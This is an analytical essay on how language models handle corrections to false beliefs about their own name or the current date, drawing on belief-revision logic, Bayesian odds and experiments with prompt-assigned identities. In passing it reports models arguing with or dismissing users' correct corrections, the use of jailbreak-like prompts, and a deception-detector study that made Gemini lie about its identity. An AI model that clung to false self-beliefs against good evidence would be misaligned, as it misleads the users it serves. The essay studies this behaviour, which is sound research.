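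Some suspicion is reasonable, because a chatbot that accepted every user's account of its situation would be easy to manipulate. Pringle mentions that Bing's early testers reportedly included hackers trying to get it to reveal its secrets. The problem in these conversations was that the models questioned only the users' claims and not their own. Gemini 2.5's output raised the possibility that the user's clock might be wrong, but did not address where its own date came from.

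GLM 5.2 and Gemini 3 accepted the correction after consulting a source themselves, and Bing accepted that it had no memory after trying to use it. This is the most promising pattern in the anecdotes, plausibly because search results are harder for a user to fake than a typed date. But some users saw Gemini 3 dismiss search results as satire, so the pattern does not always hold. The successful checks also came after the user had already argued with the model or pointed out a failure, which may have contributed. Separating these effects would require giving a model the same text many times, sometimes pasted into the user's message and sometimes returned by a tool.

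These stories don't show how often models argue with corrections. Karpathy posted his exchange because it was the most amusing one he had with Gemini 3, and Curious_Evolver's screenshots spread because Bing was rude. Neither would have had anything to post if Gemini had accepted that it was 2025 and Bing had accepted that the film was out.

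## How belief revision logic decides which belief gives way

When a correction contradicts a model's false belief about itself, the model has to give up either the belief or its trust in the source. GLM 5.2 stopped trusting the user when the user disputed the name Claude, but stopped calling itself Claude when it read the configuration file. Philosophers and computer scientists developed belief revision logic as a standard for how an ideally rational agent should make this kind of choice. It can show how the user and the file would have to differ for the same correction to fail from one and succeed from the other. Because it describes an ideal, it can't show what happens inside a language model.

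The dominant theory, AGM, comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson and is named after their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces part of it to law, because Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes in legal codes. Someone giving up a belief has the same problem as a legislature repealing a rule. The remaining beliefs or rules may still imply the one that was removed, in which case they have to decide which of those to remove as well.

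### Belief sets and three ways to change them

AGM represents what an agent believes as a set of sentences, K, which includes everything that follows logically from its members. An agent that believes "I am Claude" and "Anthropic made Claude" therefore believes "Anthropic made me", even if it has never drawn that conclusion. No real agent reasons this well, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted K as what the agent is committed to believing, which is usually more than it actually believes.

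The theory has three operations:

- Expansion, written K + p, adds the sentence p and whatever follows from it, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes p, together with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply p.
- Revision, written K * p, adds p and removes enough old beliefs to keep the set consistent.

The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two. With ¬p for "not p", it reads:

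K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To revise its beliefs by "I am GLM", an agent first gives up "I am not GLM" and then adds "I am GLM". An agent that stops after the first step has no view on whether it is GLM. When another user asked GLM 5.2 who it was, with no system prompt, its answers also took no view.

Several postulates restrict what revision may do. The success postulate requires p to belong to K * p, so the agent always ends up believing the new sentence. Another requires the result to be consistent unless p contradicts itself. If p doesn't conflict with anything in K, revision must be the same as expansion. Two logically equivalent wordings of p must also have the same effect.

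These rules don't determine which old beliefs the agent gives up. Under them, Bing could drop either of its two conflicting claims about the year, and it dropped the true one. The postulates even permit an agent to forget everything except the new sentence and its consequences whenever that sentence contradicts its beliefs. To give sensible answers, the theory must also specify which beliefs the agent would rather keep.

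### Entrenchment

In 1988, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment. The more entrenched a belief is, the more reluctantly the agent gives it up when some belief has to be dropped. In the conditions below, p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q means that p is less entrenched than q.

| Condition | Exact form | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | The ranking never goes round in a circle |
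| Dominance | If p implies q, then p ≤ q | Giving up q means giving up p too, so q can't be easier to lose |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ (p and q), or q ≤ (p and q) | "p and q" is as secure as the weaker of the two |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, p is outside K exactly when p ≤ q for every q | Whatever the agent doesn't believe sits at the bottom |
| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth | Only logical truths sit at the very top |

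Together, transitivity, dominance and conjunctiveness ensure that the agent can compare the entrenchment of any two sentences, and that a conclusion is at least as entrenched as its weakest premise.

The following rule turns the ranking into a contraction. When the agent removes p, another belief q stays if and only if

p < (p or q)

The statement "p or q" is logically the same as "if p is false, q is true". So when an agent gives up p, it keeps q if it holds "even if p is false, q is true" more firmly than it holds p. If p is a logical truth, the agent cannot give it up, and its beliefs stay the same.

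Gärdenfors ranks a belief's entrenchment by how useful it is in inquiry and how much it explains, not by whether it is true or how much evidence supports it. This is why a scientist would normally give up a single observation before a law of nature. A model's belief about its own name might therefore rank high because so many other beliefs depend on it, including those about its maker, knowledge cutoff and usual policies. A belief in the wrong name would rank just as high for the same reason. AGM requires only that beliefs be revised consistently, so an agent can satisfy every postulate while being wrong about nearly everything.

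### GLM and the configuration file, step by step

Suppose an agent in GLM 5.2's position starts with four beliefs.

| Belief | Rank |
|---|---|
| If the user says I am GLM, I am GLM | 2 |
| I am Claude | 3 |
| If the configuration file says I am GLM, I am GLM | 4 |
| Nothing is both Claude and GLM | 5 |

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. If hidden text had supplied the name Claude, rank 3 would stand for how much the agent trusts that text. A belief that follows from others gets the rank of the weakest belief it depends on.

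The new information has to be "the user says I am GLM" rather than "I am GLM". Otherwise the success postulate would make the agent accept the correction at once, and there would be no failure to explain. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, recommend treating unreliable sensors the same way. The agent is certain that the sensor gave a particular reading, but leaves open whether the reading is right.

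When the agent hears the user, this happens:

1. The four beliefs already imply that the user will not say it is GLM. If it is Claude, and nothing is both, then it is not GLM. If the user's word on this is reliable, the user won't say otherwise. "The user does not say I am GLM" is therefore in the belief set, with rank 2.
2. The user says it. By the Levi identity, the agent must remove "the user does not say I am GLM" before it can add the opposite.
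3. "I am Claude" stays if "even if the user says I am GLM, I am Claude" ranks above 2. That sentence follows from "I am Claude", so it has rank 3, and the name stays.
4. Trust in the user stays if "even if the user says I am GLM, then if the user says I am GLM, I am" ranks above 2. This clumsy sentence only repeats the original belief, which has rank 2. Trust in the user goes.
5. Trust in the file and the belief that nothing is both rank above 2 anyway, so they stay. The agent adds "the user says I am GLM" and concludes that the user is wrong.

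The agent then reads the file, which says the agent is GLM, so it has to remove its belief "The file does not say I am GLM". That belief has rank 3 because it follows from "I am Claude" (3), trust in the file (4) and the belief that nothing is both Claude and GLM (5). "I am Claude" would stay only if "even if the file says I am GLM, I am Claude" ranked above 3. But the beliefs above 3 imply the opposite, because an agent that trusts the file and accepts that nothing is both must conclude from what the file says that it isn't Claude. The agent therefore gives up "I am Claude". It keeps its trust in the file, at rank 4, and when it adds what it has read, it concludes that it is GLM, so the user was right.

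In each conflict, the agent gives up the weakest belief involved. When the user contradicted it, the agent gave up its trust in the user, and when the file did, it gave up its belief about the name. This rule explains both outcomes without assuming that the agent is generally stubborn or that its character changed.

The agent would accept the correction only if its trust in the user ranked above its belief about its name. If that trust rose only from 2 to 3, the two would tie, and the rule would remove both, leaving the agent with no belief about whether it was Claude or GLM.

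The reasoning here is valid, but the ranking is hard to defend because the user could have edited the file. An agent that considered this would trust the file somewhat less. It might still trust the file more than the user's word, since forging a file takes more effort than typing a false sentence, but the difference should be small.

### Logics that let the agent refuse

The success postulate is the most controversial of the basic rules for revision. Friedman and Halpern disagree with an earlier writer who called it "beyond controversy". They argue that it makes sense if the agent revises only after deciding to accept something, but that observing something is not the same as accepting it. In their example, a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones drops a 5-kilogram textbook and a 500-milligram novel from the tower of Pisa, and the books land together. The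 scientist will probably not give up the theory after one such experiment, but may after several.

In the GLM example, the success postulate is harmless because it only requires the agent to believe that the user said something. In other logics, the input is "I am GLM" itself, and the agent can reject it.

Makinson's screened revision, from 1997, protects a core of beliefs. If new information is consistent with the core, the agent accepts it and revises its other beliefs as usual. Otherwise it changes nothing. xAI's instruction that Grok should "represent the identity you already know" has roughly this effect, because it puts the model's identity in the core. Credibility-limited revision, which Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues proposed in 2001, instead specifies which sentences the agent finds credible. The agent revises its beliefs by a new sentence if it is credible and ignores it otherwise.

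In their simplest forms, neither a protected core nor credibility-limited revision fits GLM 5.2. If "I am Claude" had been in a protected core, the file would have failed to change it too. Credibility-limited revision accepts or rejects a sentence regardless of its source, so it would treat "I am GLM" the same way whether it came from a user or a file. It may better fit the identity-swap experiment, where the source stayed the same and several models accepted other names from a one-line prompt but refused to say they were ChatGPT.

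Agents can also accept part of a correction. In selective revision, the agent first weakens the new sentence and then revises its beliefs to include the weaker version. Gemini 2.5 did something similar when it conceded that April 2025 was not *far* in the future but kept assuming it was 2024.

An agent that changes its belief about the date may not need to admit an error. Logicians distinguish revision, which handles new information about an unchanged world, from update, which handles a change in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If they learn that there is a book on the table, they should conclude that there is no magazine. If they learn instead that somebody has since put a book there, they should not conclude this, because the magazine may already have been there.

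"It is 2024" was true when much of Gemini 3's training text was written. If Gemini treated the correction as an update, it could keep all of that text and add that time has passed. Treating it as a revision means looking for a mistake, and Gemini attributed the mistake to the user's evidence. If this is right, a model should resist less when told how long ago its training ended than when told it has the year wrong. This is a guess based on the logic, but it would be easy to test.

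AGM does not cover every kind of resistance to correction. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that the traditional theory covers beliefs about the world but not an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. AGM can handle "I am Claude" because it is an ordinary claim about the world. But it cannot express or revise Kimi K2 Thinking's statement that persuasion could not change its identity, because that is a claim about which of its beliefs can change.

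### Repeating a correction

AGM describes a single revision. After the agent has revised, it has a new belief set, but the theory doesn't supply the new ranking that it would need for the next correction. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argue that the AGM postulates are therefore too weak for sequences of observations, and add four more. If an agent learns p and then q:

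- when q implies p, the result is the same as learning q alone;
- when q contradicts p, the result is also the same as learning q alone;
- if learning q alone would leave the agent believing p, learning p first doesn't change that;
- if learning q alone would not make the agent reject p, learning p first doesn't make it do so.

These conditions are easiest to understand in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The agent orders these worlds by plausibility. Learning p can move the worlds where p is true relative to those where it is false, but it shouldn't change the order within either group.

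Under the condition about contradictions, an agent that accepts "you are GLM" and then accepts "you are Claude" ends up as if it had never heard the first statement. This is awkward in conversations because, if revision always succeeds, the agent believes whatever it was told last, however good the earlier evidence was.

Ranking functions, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn devised in the early 1980s, add the missing degrees of firmness. A ranking function assigns 0 to each possible world that the agent thinks may well be the actual one, and higher numbers to more surprising worlds. A proposition's rank is the lowest number among the worlds where it is true. The agent believes p if "not p" has a rank above 0, and the higher that rank is, the firmer the belief.

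Camargo compares several rules for changing these numbers. In one, the agent adds 1 to every world where the new sentence is false, then subtracts the lowest number from every world so that at least one is at 0. Suppose the agent starts with the Claude world at 0 and the GLM world at 3, and hears "you are GLM" several times.

| Corrections | Claude world | GLM world | The agent believes it is |
|---|---|---|---|
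| 0 | 0 | 3 | Claude |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Claude |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Claude |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | neither in particular |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | GLM |

Two corrections weaken the belief a lot without changing the agent's answers. The rule violates success because the agent doesn't believe the first correction when it hears it. Another of Camargo's rules deletes every world where the new sentence is false. An agent that follows this rule accepts the first correction immediately, but if that correction was wrong, it has no Claude world left to return to.

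The one-step rule counts every correction equally, which is fine if each comes from a different source but badly wrong if one user keeps repeating the same claim. Treating reports as the input avoids this mistake. After the first message, the agent already believes that the user says it is GLM, so under the AGM postulates, hearing it again does not change the agent's beliefs.

Friedman and Halpern object that hearing something again can still strengthen a belief, even if it leaves the belief set unchanged. They are right, but a user's repetition should usually strengthen it only a little, because a user who is mistaken or trying to trick the model will repeat a false claim about as readily as an honest, well-informed user will repeat a true one. Agreement among a configuration file, a billing record and the maker's documentation is stronger evidence, because each would have to be wrong for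 its own reason. If all three were copied from the same faulty list, though, they would count as little more than one source.

### The same argument with probabilities

Bayes' rule is the standard method for changing degrees of belief. After learning s, the new probability of x is the old probability of "s and x" divided by the old probability of s. The rule is easier to apply here with odds. If a correction is 20 times more likely when the model is GLM than when it is Claude, the correction divides the odds in favor of Claude over GLM by 20.

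Suppose an agent is 99.9% certain that it is Claude and considers GLM the only alternative. It then receives three independent corrections of this strength.

| Independent corrections | Odds of Claude to GLM | Probability of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 | about 50 to 1 | 98% |
| 2 | about 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 3 | about 1 to 8 | 11% |

This works like the ranking example, but on a finer scale. Odds of 999 to 1 are about three powers of ten, and each correction removes about 1.3 of them, so it takes three corrections to overturn the belief.

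Suppose instead that a single user made all three statements, and that each repetition is only 1.1 times as likely if the user is right as if the user is wrong. After all three, the agent should still be about 97.6% certain that it is Claude.

An agent that still calls itself Claude after two good corrections may therefore be responding properly to the evidence. Its starting confidence of 99.9% is more suspect. In the sweep of 190 models, about 8% of answers gave a wrong name. A model that knew this and had nothing else to go on should start at 92%, and one correction of the same strength would lower its confidence to about 37%. The error rate varies enormously between models, so 8% is only a first estimate. If the starting confidence is the problem, teaching models how often they are wrong about themselves would be more useful than teaching them to weigh evidence better.

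The factor of 20 is also open to doubt, because many users tell a chatbot false things about itself for fun or to get around its rules. If a correction were only three times as likely when it is true as when it is false, it would take seven independent corrections to bring the agent's confidence below 50%. If the agent started at exactly 100%, no number of corrections would be enough.

These figures describe what a model should do, but some evidence suggests that models don't do it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) compared language models' confidence with Bayesian norms and found that the models broadly followed the norms for evidence that supports a claim, but not for evidence against it or for irrelevant evidence. A correction is evidence against a claim, so it is one of the kinds of evidence the models handled worse.

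### Whether a belief falls with its reasons

Gemini 2.5 said that its "internal system clock" showed 2024, but it has no such clock. Would convincing it that the clock does not exist also have changed its belief about the year?

The computer scientist Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system was an early program that recorded the reasons for each belief. When a reason fails, the system drops the beliefs that depend on it, unless something else still supports them. If Gemini had worked like this, and the clock had been its only reason, removing the clock would have made it drop its belief about the year. On a coherence view, an agent can keep a belief that has lost its original reason, as long as the belief fits well with the agent's other beliefs. The belief "it is 2024" fits very well with training text that ends in 2024.

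Gemini probably produced the clock to defend a date it had learned from its training text. If so, refuting the clock would leave the date unchanged on either view.

People can also hold the same beliefs for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob derives the second from the first because he believes that Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Ms. Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Logicians represent this difference with belief bases, which list the beliefs an agent holds in their own right and leave out those it derives from them.

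Two models that call themselves Claude could differ in the same way. One might have learned "I am Claude" and "Anthropic made me" as separate facts, while the other inferred its maker from its name. If a deployer successfully corrected the name, the first model would still say that Anthropic made it, and a deployer who checked only the name would not notice.

Belief bases also avoid a problem with AGM's most disputed postulate, recovery. Under recovery, an agent that gives up a belief and later readopts it must also regain every other belief it lost by giving it up. Suppose a model believes it is Claude Opus 4.8, learns that its source was unreliable, and gives up the belief that it is any kind of Claude. It then learns from a good source that it is some Claude model. Recovery requires it to believe again that it is Opus 4.8, although the new source did not mention a version. With a belief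 base, the model does not regain its belief about the version.

Belief bases are not equivalent to the view that beliefs need foundations, nor are AGM's belief sets equivalent to coherence theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a belief set is full of trivial consequences, such as "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France", and no coherence theorist thinks that these help to justify anything. Language models may not match either picture well. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) found that models often drop conclusions that other evidence still supports.

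### Does the ranking explain anything?

The explanation that GLM 5.2 kept its name because the name was more entrenched than its trust in the user is circular if the only evidence for it is that the model kept the name. Some ranking of beliefs will fit almost any single outcome.

A ranking starts to explain a model's behavior when it predicts a case that wasn't used to construct it. GLM's ranking puts the file above the name and the name above the user. If we also assume that trust in a source carries over from one subject to another, GLM should give the file's figure when the file and the user disagree about GLM's context length. If it gives the user's figure, either the ranking or the assumption is wrong.

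Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) came close to such a test in *Whose Facts Win?*, though not for self-beliefs. They gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, product or place, so the models had no trained knowledge to rely on. They then measured how far the probability of each answer shifted when they attributed the tables to different kinds of source. Every model's preferences were transitive, as an entrenchment ranking requires, and 11 of the 13 preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. So models can rank sources consistently, and researchers can measure that ranking before using it to make predictions.

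The ranking was also fragile, since repeating information from less credible sources could reverse a model's preference. Treating reports as inputs is supposed to prevent this mistake. The models were asked which source they found more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons a model's answer was significantly opposed to the preference it acted on. A deployer therefore can't discover a model's ranking by asking for it.

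Rankings may also differ between prompts and languages. Claude Opus 4.8 gave its own name far more reliably in traditional than in simplified Chinese, and Gemini 3 accepted search results in Karpathy's conversation but treated them as satire in other conversations. Assigning a separate ranking to each setting could explain these differences, but with enough rankings the theory would fit any result. It is useful for prediction only if one ranking holds across a reasonable range of prompts.

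Language models do not have belief sets in AGM's sense. They contradict themselves, miss obvious consequences and respond differently to equivalent wordings. Contradiction is especially damaging to the theory because everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so AGM's only inconsistent belief set contains every sentence. Belief bases handle contradiction better, since they can contain one without containing every sentence. Even if language models did have belief sets, exact revision would be computationally intractable in the worst case, as Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM*. They also note that AGM requires a ranking but offers little guidance on where to get one.

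*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 open problems with treating model editing, which changes a fact by adjusting a model's weights, as rational belief revision. Several apply equally to corrections in a conversation. One is that a model may be less like an agent with one set of beliefs than like a simulator of many agents. If so, it is unclear whose belief the correction is meant to change. The ranking in the GLM example would then belong to the character the model was playing, and a different prompt could bring in a character with another ranking.

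A model's confidence is also hard to measure. A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer 80% of the time, or by always giving it and adding "I am 80% sure". Hase and colleagues point out that nobody knows which reflects the model's actual degree of belief. A model might say it is certain that it is Claude but give another name in a third of its answers, and the result of the probability calculation above would depend on which figure was used.

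Hase and colleagues also doubt that training teaches models to revise beliefs at all. Pretraining text doesn't change while the model learns from it, and post-training rewards truthful answers as judged by a fixed set of labels, so neither requires the model to update its beliefs as the world changes. They note as contrary evidence that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than unreliable ones during fine-tuning.

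To measure how far an edited model falls short of a rational agent, researchers trained a small language model, with 83 million parameters, on 204 million tokens about an artificial world based on Wikidata. In that world, some facts made others more likely. For example, where someone studied affected their probable occupation. A Bayesian model of the same data supplied the correct answer after each edit. The edited language model always gave the new fact when asked for it directly, but when that fact should have changed the answer to a related question, it gave the right answer only 1% of the time. In one case, the researchers changed the university a woman had attended, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model still rated producer as more likely.

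This is a stark example of a model giving the corrected answer when asked directly but failing to use it when another answer depends on it. Hase and colleagues caution that their model was too small to have some basic logical skills, and that a larger one might do better. They also changed the model's weights, whereas a user who corrects a chatbot changes only the text it reads. A large model can reason about that text before it answers, so it may apply a correction more widely, or find a reason to reject it.

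## Experiments that correct a model through its prompt

Users and most deployers can correct a model's mistakes about itself only through its prompt. Some researchers have tested this by telling a model who it is and checking to what extent it adopts the name. Many more have shown a model a document that contradicts something it learned in training, such as the name of a film's director. The document experiments are larger and better controlled, but they apply to a model's beliefs about itself only by analogy.

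### Assigning a name in one line

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* used one line in the system prompt to tell a model either its real name or a rival's. The model then received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and had to write one of them after each word in a list. The list included "I", "me" and "mine", as well as "they", "them" and "theirs". A model that takes itself to be GPT should write "GPT" after "mine" and "Gemini" after "theirs". The researchers ran 240 separate queries per condition. The table shows the average share of words that the model sorted in line with its real name, so 50% is chance.

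| Model and rival name | Told its real name | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 99% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | 81% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | 77% | 4% |

GPT-4o took on whichever name the line gave it. Gemini 2.0 Flash took on the name Claude just as readily, but split the words almost evenly when told it was GPT. That split is the only clear sign of resistance in the table.

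The assigned name also affected tasks unrelated to identity. With no system prompt, the API version of GPT-4o showed no preference between its own name and its rivals' when it sorted words like "love" and "war". When told in the prompt that it was ChatGPT, it favored GPT over 90% of the time, and when told that it was a rival, it favored that rival over 99% of the time. Similar biases appeared when models evaluated job candidates and AI products. Because the models used the assigned identity without being asked about it, these results are stronger evidence of the prompt's effect than a direct answer about identity would be.

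The name in the prompt may have shifted the models' preferences only by drawing attention to that name. To check, the researchers wrote "You are not ChatGPT" instead, and the preference often moved toward the other model. They also told the models to be neutral, reasoning that a model that was only role-playing would comply, but Gemini's preferences stayed the same. This test is less convincing, because a model could be role-playing as Claude and still be bad at being neutral.

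These results show how easily one line in the prompt can give a model a belief about itself that it lacks. They are weaker evidence about replacing an existing belief, because the models had little to replace. Both had answered Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude they were.

### A false name that survived questioning

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) wanted an example of a model lying so they could test lie detectors on it. They told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, so that saying "Qwen" would be a lie if Gemini still believed it was Gemini. But Gemini behaved as if it believed the prompt. It went back to its real name only after long questioning with convincing evidence that it should ignore the prompt's claim, or after contrived prompts resembling jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules).

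The wording of the line made a large difference. If it read "Pretend you are" Qwen, Gemini would resume its own identity when a user wrote "You can stop roleplaying now." That message almost always ended more theatrical roles, such as a secret agent guarding a facility under the White House.

Smith and colleagues conclude that a plausible new identity can change what the model believes, while an obvious pretence only gets it to play a role. They considered a simpler explanation, that Google trained Gemini to keep obeying its system prompt, but rejected it because Gemini gave up the identity more readily when the prompt told it to pretend. That difference does not rule out the simpler explanation. A user can call off a pretence without contradicting the instruction to pretend, but "You are Qwen" has no such natural end. A model that was only following its system prompt carefully would therefore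 stop pretending when asked but keep claiming to be Qwen.

Four models also judged whether they would be likely to meet each system prompt in real use, and all four rated the Qwen prompts far more plausible than the theatrical ones. Stickiness therefore correlates with plausibility, although part of the evidence is anecdotal and the pattern may be specific to Gemini. Gemma 27B, a smaller Google model, found the theatrical prompts much more believable.

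With an empty system prompt, users could not easily get Gemini to act as if it were Qwen. Gemini kept a false name from the system prompt when users disputed it, and it kept its true name when users proposed a false one. In belief revision logic, both results fit a ranking that puts the system prompt first, the trained name second and the user third. Smith and colleagues don't report how often users succeeded in either case.

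*Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* also used system prompts to give models contradictory identities. Each model rated how much it would like to switch to other identities. Even GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which should be better than earlier models at noticing the contradiction, showed a weaker preference for keeping the identity they had.

Formatting alone can change how a model describes itself. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) compared eight small open models with and without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. With the template, the models produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and fewer phrases such as "I feel". In three of the models, adding a particular direction to the internal activations had the same effect without the template, while a random direction of the same size did little. An experimenter who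 corrects a model and also changes the formatting therefore can't tell which of the two changed its self-description.

### Evidence that the model collects itself

In several of the incidents described earlier, a model conceded it was wrong after checking a source itself. Letting a confused model investigate what it is might therefore help correct it. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, gave recent models free access to the web and let them write code to test their own capabilities, but the models barely changed their estimates of themselves.

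Variengien, who describes these as quick results, had first asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, which model they were. The models could give several guesses, each with a probability. They identified their family but not their tier, such as Haiku or Opus, or their version. They also estimated their own ability poorly. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a general measure of model ability.

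Most of the change that occurred came from a single inference. A model would find out where its training data ended and conclude that it must have been released after that date, which ruled out every earlier model. A good result on a coding test rules out much less unless the model knows how each candidate would have scored, and its training data can't include the scores of models released later. The models could have looked up those scores on the web, though, so missing information is not the whole explanation.

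Variengien suggests that models base their self-image more on training text about earlier models than on their own behavior. Models have solved very hard tasks millions of times during training but seem to have no memory of it. *Know Thyself?* found similarly poor self-knowledge when it asked ten models which of them had written a text. They were right about 10% of the time on 100-word texts and 11% on 500-word texts, compared with 10% for random guessing, and only four ever picked themselves. A model that can't recognize its own writing will learn little about its identity from what it writes.

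Nobody told Variengien's models that they were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to an explicit correction. It does make it seem less likely that access to evidence is enough to correct a model. Gemini 3 corrected its mistake about the year once it could search, but it could find the year on any news page. No web page shows which model is reading it.

### A document against trained knowledge

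Studies of how models handle documents that contradict their training have produced seemingly incompatible results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed the document about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes this gap to the quality of the documents. Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the old answer. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported the new answer throughout.

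Jeripity Venkata tested five models in three situations, and argues that other disagreements arise because researchers have compared these different situations. The tests used up to 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. In each situation, the model saw a one-sentence document with a false answer.

- Lone document: the model read the document and then the question.
- Competing answer: the model first answered the question, and its answer stayed in the conversation. The user then wrote that a new source disagreed, supplied the document and asked again.
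- Stated preference: the prompt told the model which source to use. In one version, it warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to rely on its own knowledge.

The table shows how often each model gave the document's false answer. "Well-known" means the third of subjects with the most Wikipedia page views.

| Model | Lone document | Competing answer | Competing answer, well-known | Told to use own knowledge |
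|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 54% | 51% |

When the document is alone, nothing else in the text supports the trained answer, and most models follow the document however famous the subject is. Once the model has given its own answer, the text supports both sides, and the strength of the trained knowledge starts to matter. Claude gave up 95% of its answers about obscure subjects but only 72% of those about well-known ones. (DeepSeek's low figures partly reflect evasion, since it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time.)

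Reporting the model's answer back to it did not have the same effect. When a single message contained "You said", the model's answer and then the document, GPT-5.5 still followed the document 98% of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the model has to have given the answer in its own turn. This is plausible, but only the prompt with the separate turn included a statement that a new source disagreed, and that statement may have made the model more careful.

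If a model's beliefs about itself work the same way, it should accept a correction more readily before it has said who it is than afterwards. That would help to explain why one line in a system prompt often works while an argument in mid-conversation fails. But these questions were about films and books, and the models had no special training to defend their answers, whereas they often do for their own names.

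The experiment also found that Llama kept its correct answers more often than its mistakes. When a single message reported its earlier answer, Llama followed the false document 57% of the time if that answer had been right and 83% if it had been wrong. The other four models showed no significant difference, so mistakes may not be easier to correct in general. False self-beliefs may also differ from other mistakes. "I am ChatGPT" is false when DeepSeek generates it, but sentences like it are common in training text, so a model might stick to it as firmly as to a well-known fact.

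Telling the models which source to trust had the largest effect. When the prompt told them to use only the document, every model gave the false answer every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, the three closed models rarely gave it. xAI used the second kind of instruction when it told Grok to keep to its existing knowledge of its identity.

### Plausibility, explanation and repetition

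In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied how believable the contradiction was. They first looked for answers that a model gave consistently across several wordings of a question. They then showed it passages that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. If the model's answer was that a boulder from an asteroid had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction might be that the gravity of Mars made them, and an absurd one that a dance party did.

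When the task called for GPT-5.2's own knowledge, the model picked its original answer 89.2% of the time after a passage that supported it, 71.8% after a passage that contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7% after one that contradicted it plausibly. Stronger instructions changed the models' overall accuracy but not this pattern. Believable text can therefore override a model's answer even when the model is supposed to ignore the text.

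The last figure is hard to reconcile with the result for GPT-5.5, which followed the false document only 6% of the time under a similar instruction. The documents probably explain much of the difference. Jeripity Venkata used a single false sentence and an explicit warning. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so the passages were realistic and factually checked. When GPT-5.2 failed to follow the instruction, it was often switching from one defensible answer to another, as a person who had just read a good source might.

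GPT-5.2 was too easily persuaded by text it should have ignored, but it also held on to its own answer when it should have followed the text. When the task required it to rely only on the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with it. Across models, believable contradictions were not consistently easier to follow than absurd ones on this task.

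Explaining a correction might make a model more likely to believe it. When Sun and colleagues added explanations of why a passage conflicted with the model's view, models relied on the passage more, whether or not that helped. Repeating the passage until the text was equally long worked about as well or better. The errors that remained after repetition tended to favor whichever answer appeared more often in the text.

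Mentioning the old answer may also undermine a correction. Sun and colleagues describe work by Kortukov and colleagues, who found that models were more likely to keep a mistaken answer if it appeared, even in passing, in the text they had just read. This suggests writing "You are GLM" rather than "You are GLM, not Claude". But the effect may not apply to names, since "You are not ChatGPT" tended to weaken the preference for ChatGPT in the word-sorting experiment.

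### Reasoning from the corrected fact

A model can accept a new fact and still fail to reason from it. To answer "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested whether models can do both, using yes-or-no questions about causes.

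When the prompt stated something the models already knew, such as that heavy rain causes flooding, they answered related questions correctly at least 90% of the time. When it added something new, accuracy fell to between 60 and 75%. In one example, the models were told that rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, then asked whether rain improves his health. When the prompt contradicted what the models knew, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is what guessing would give. This was true of both GPT-4o and GPT-5, and training GPT-4o on 160 examples helped only a little.

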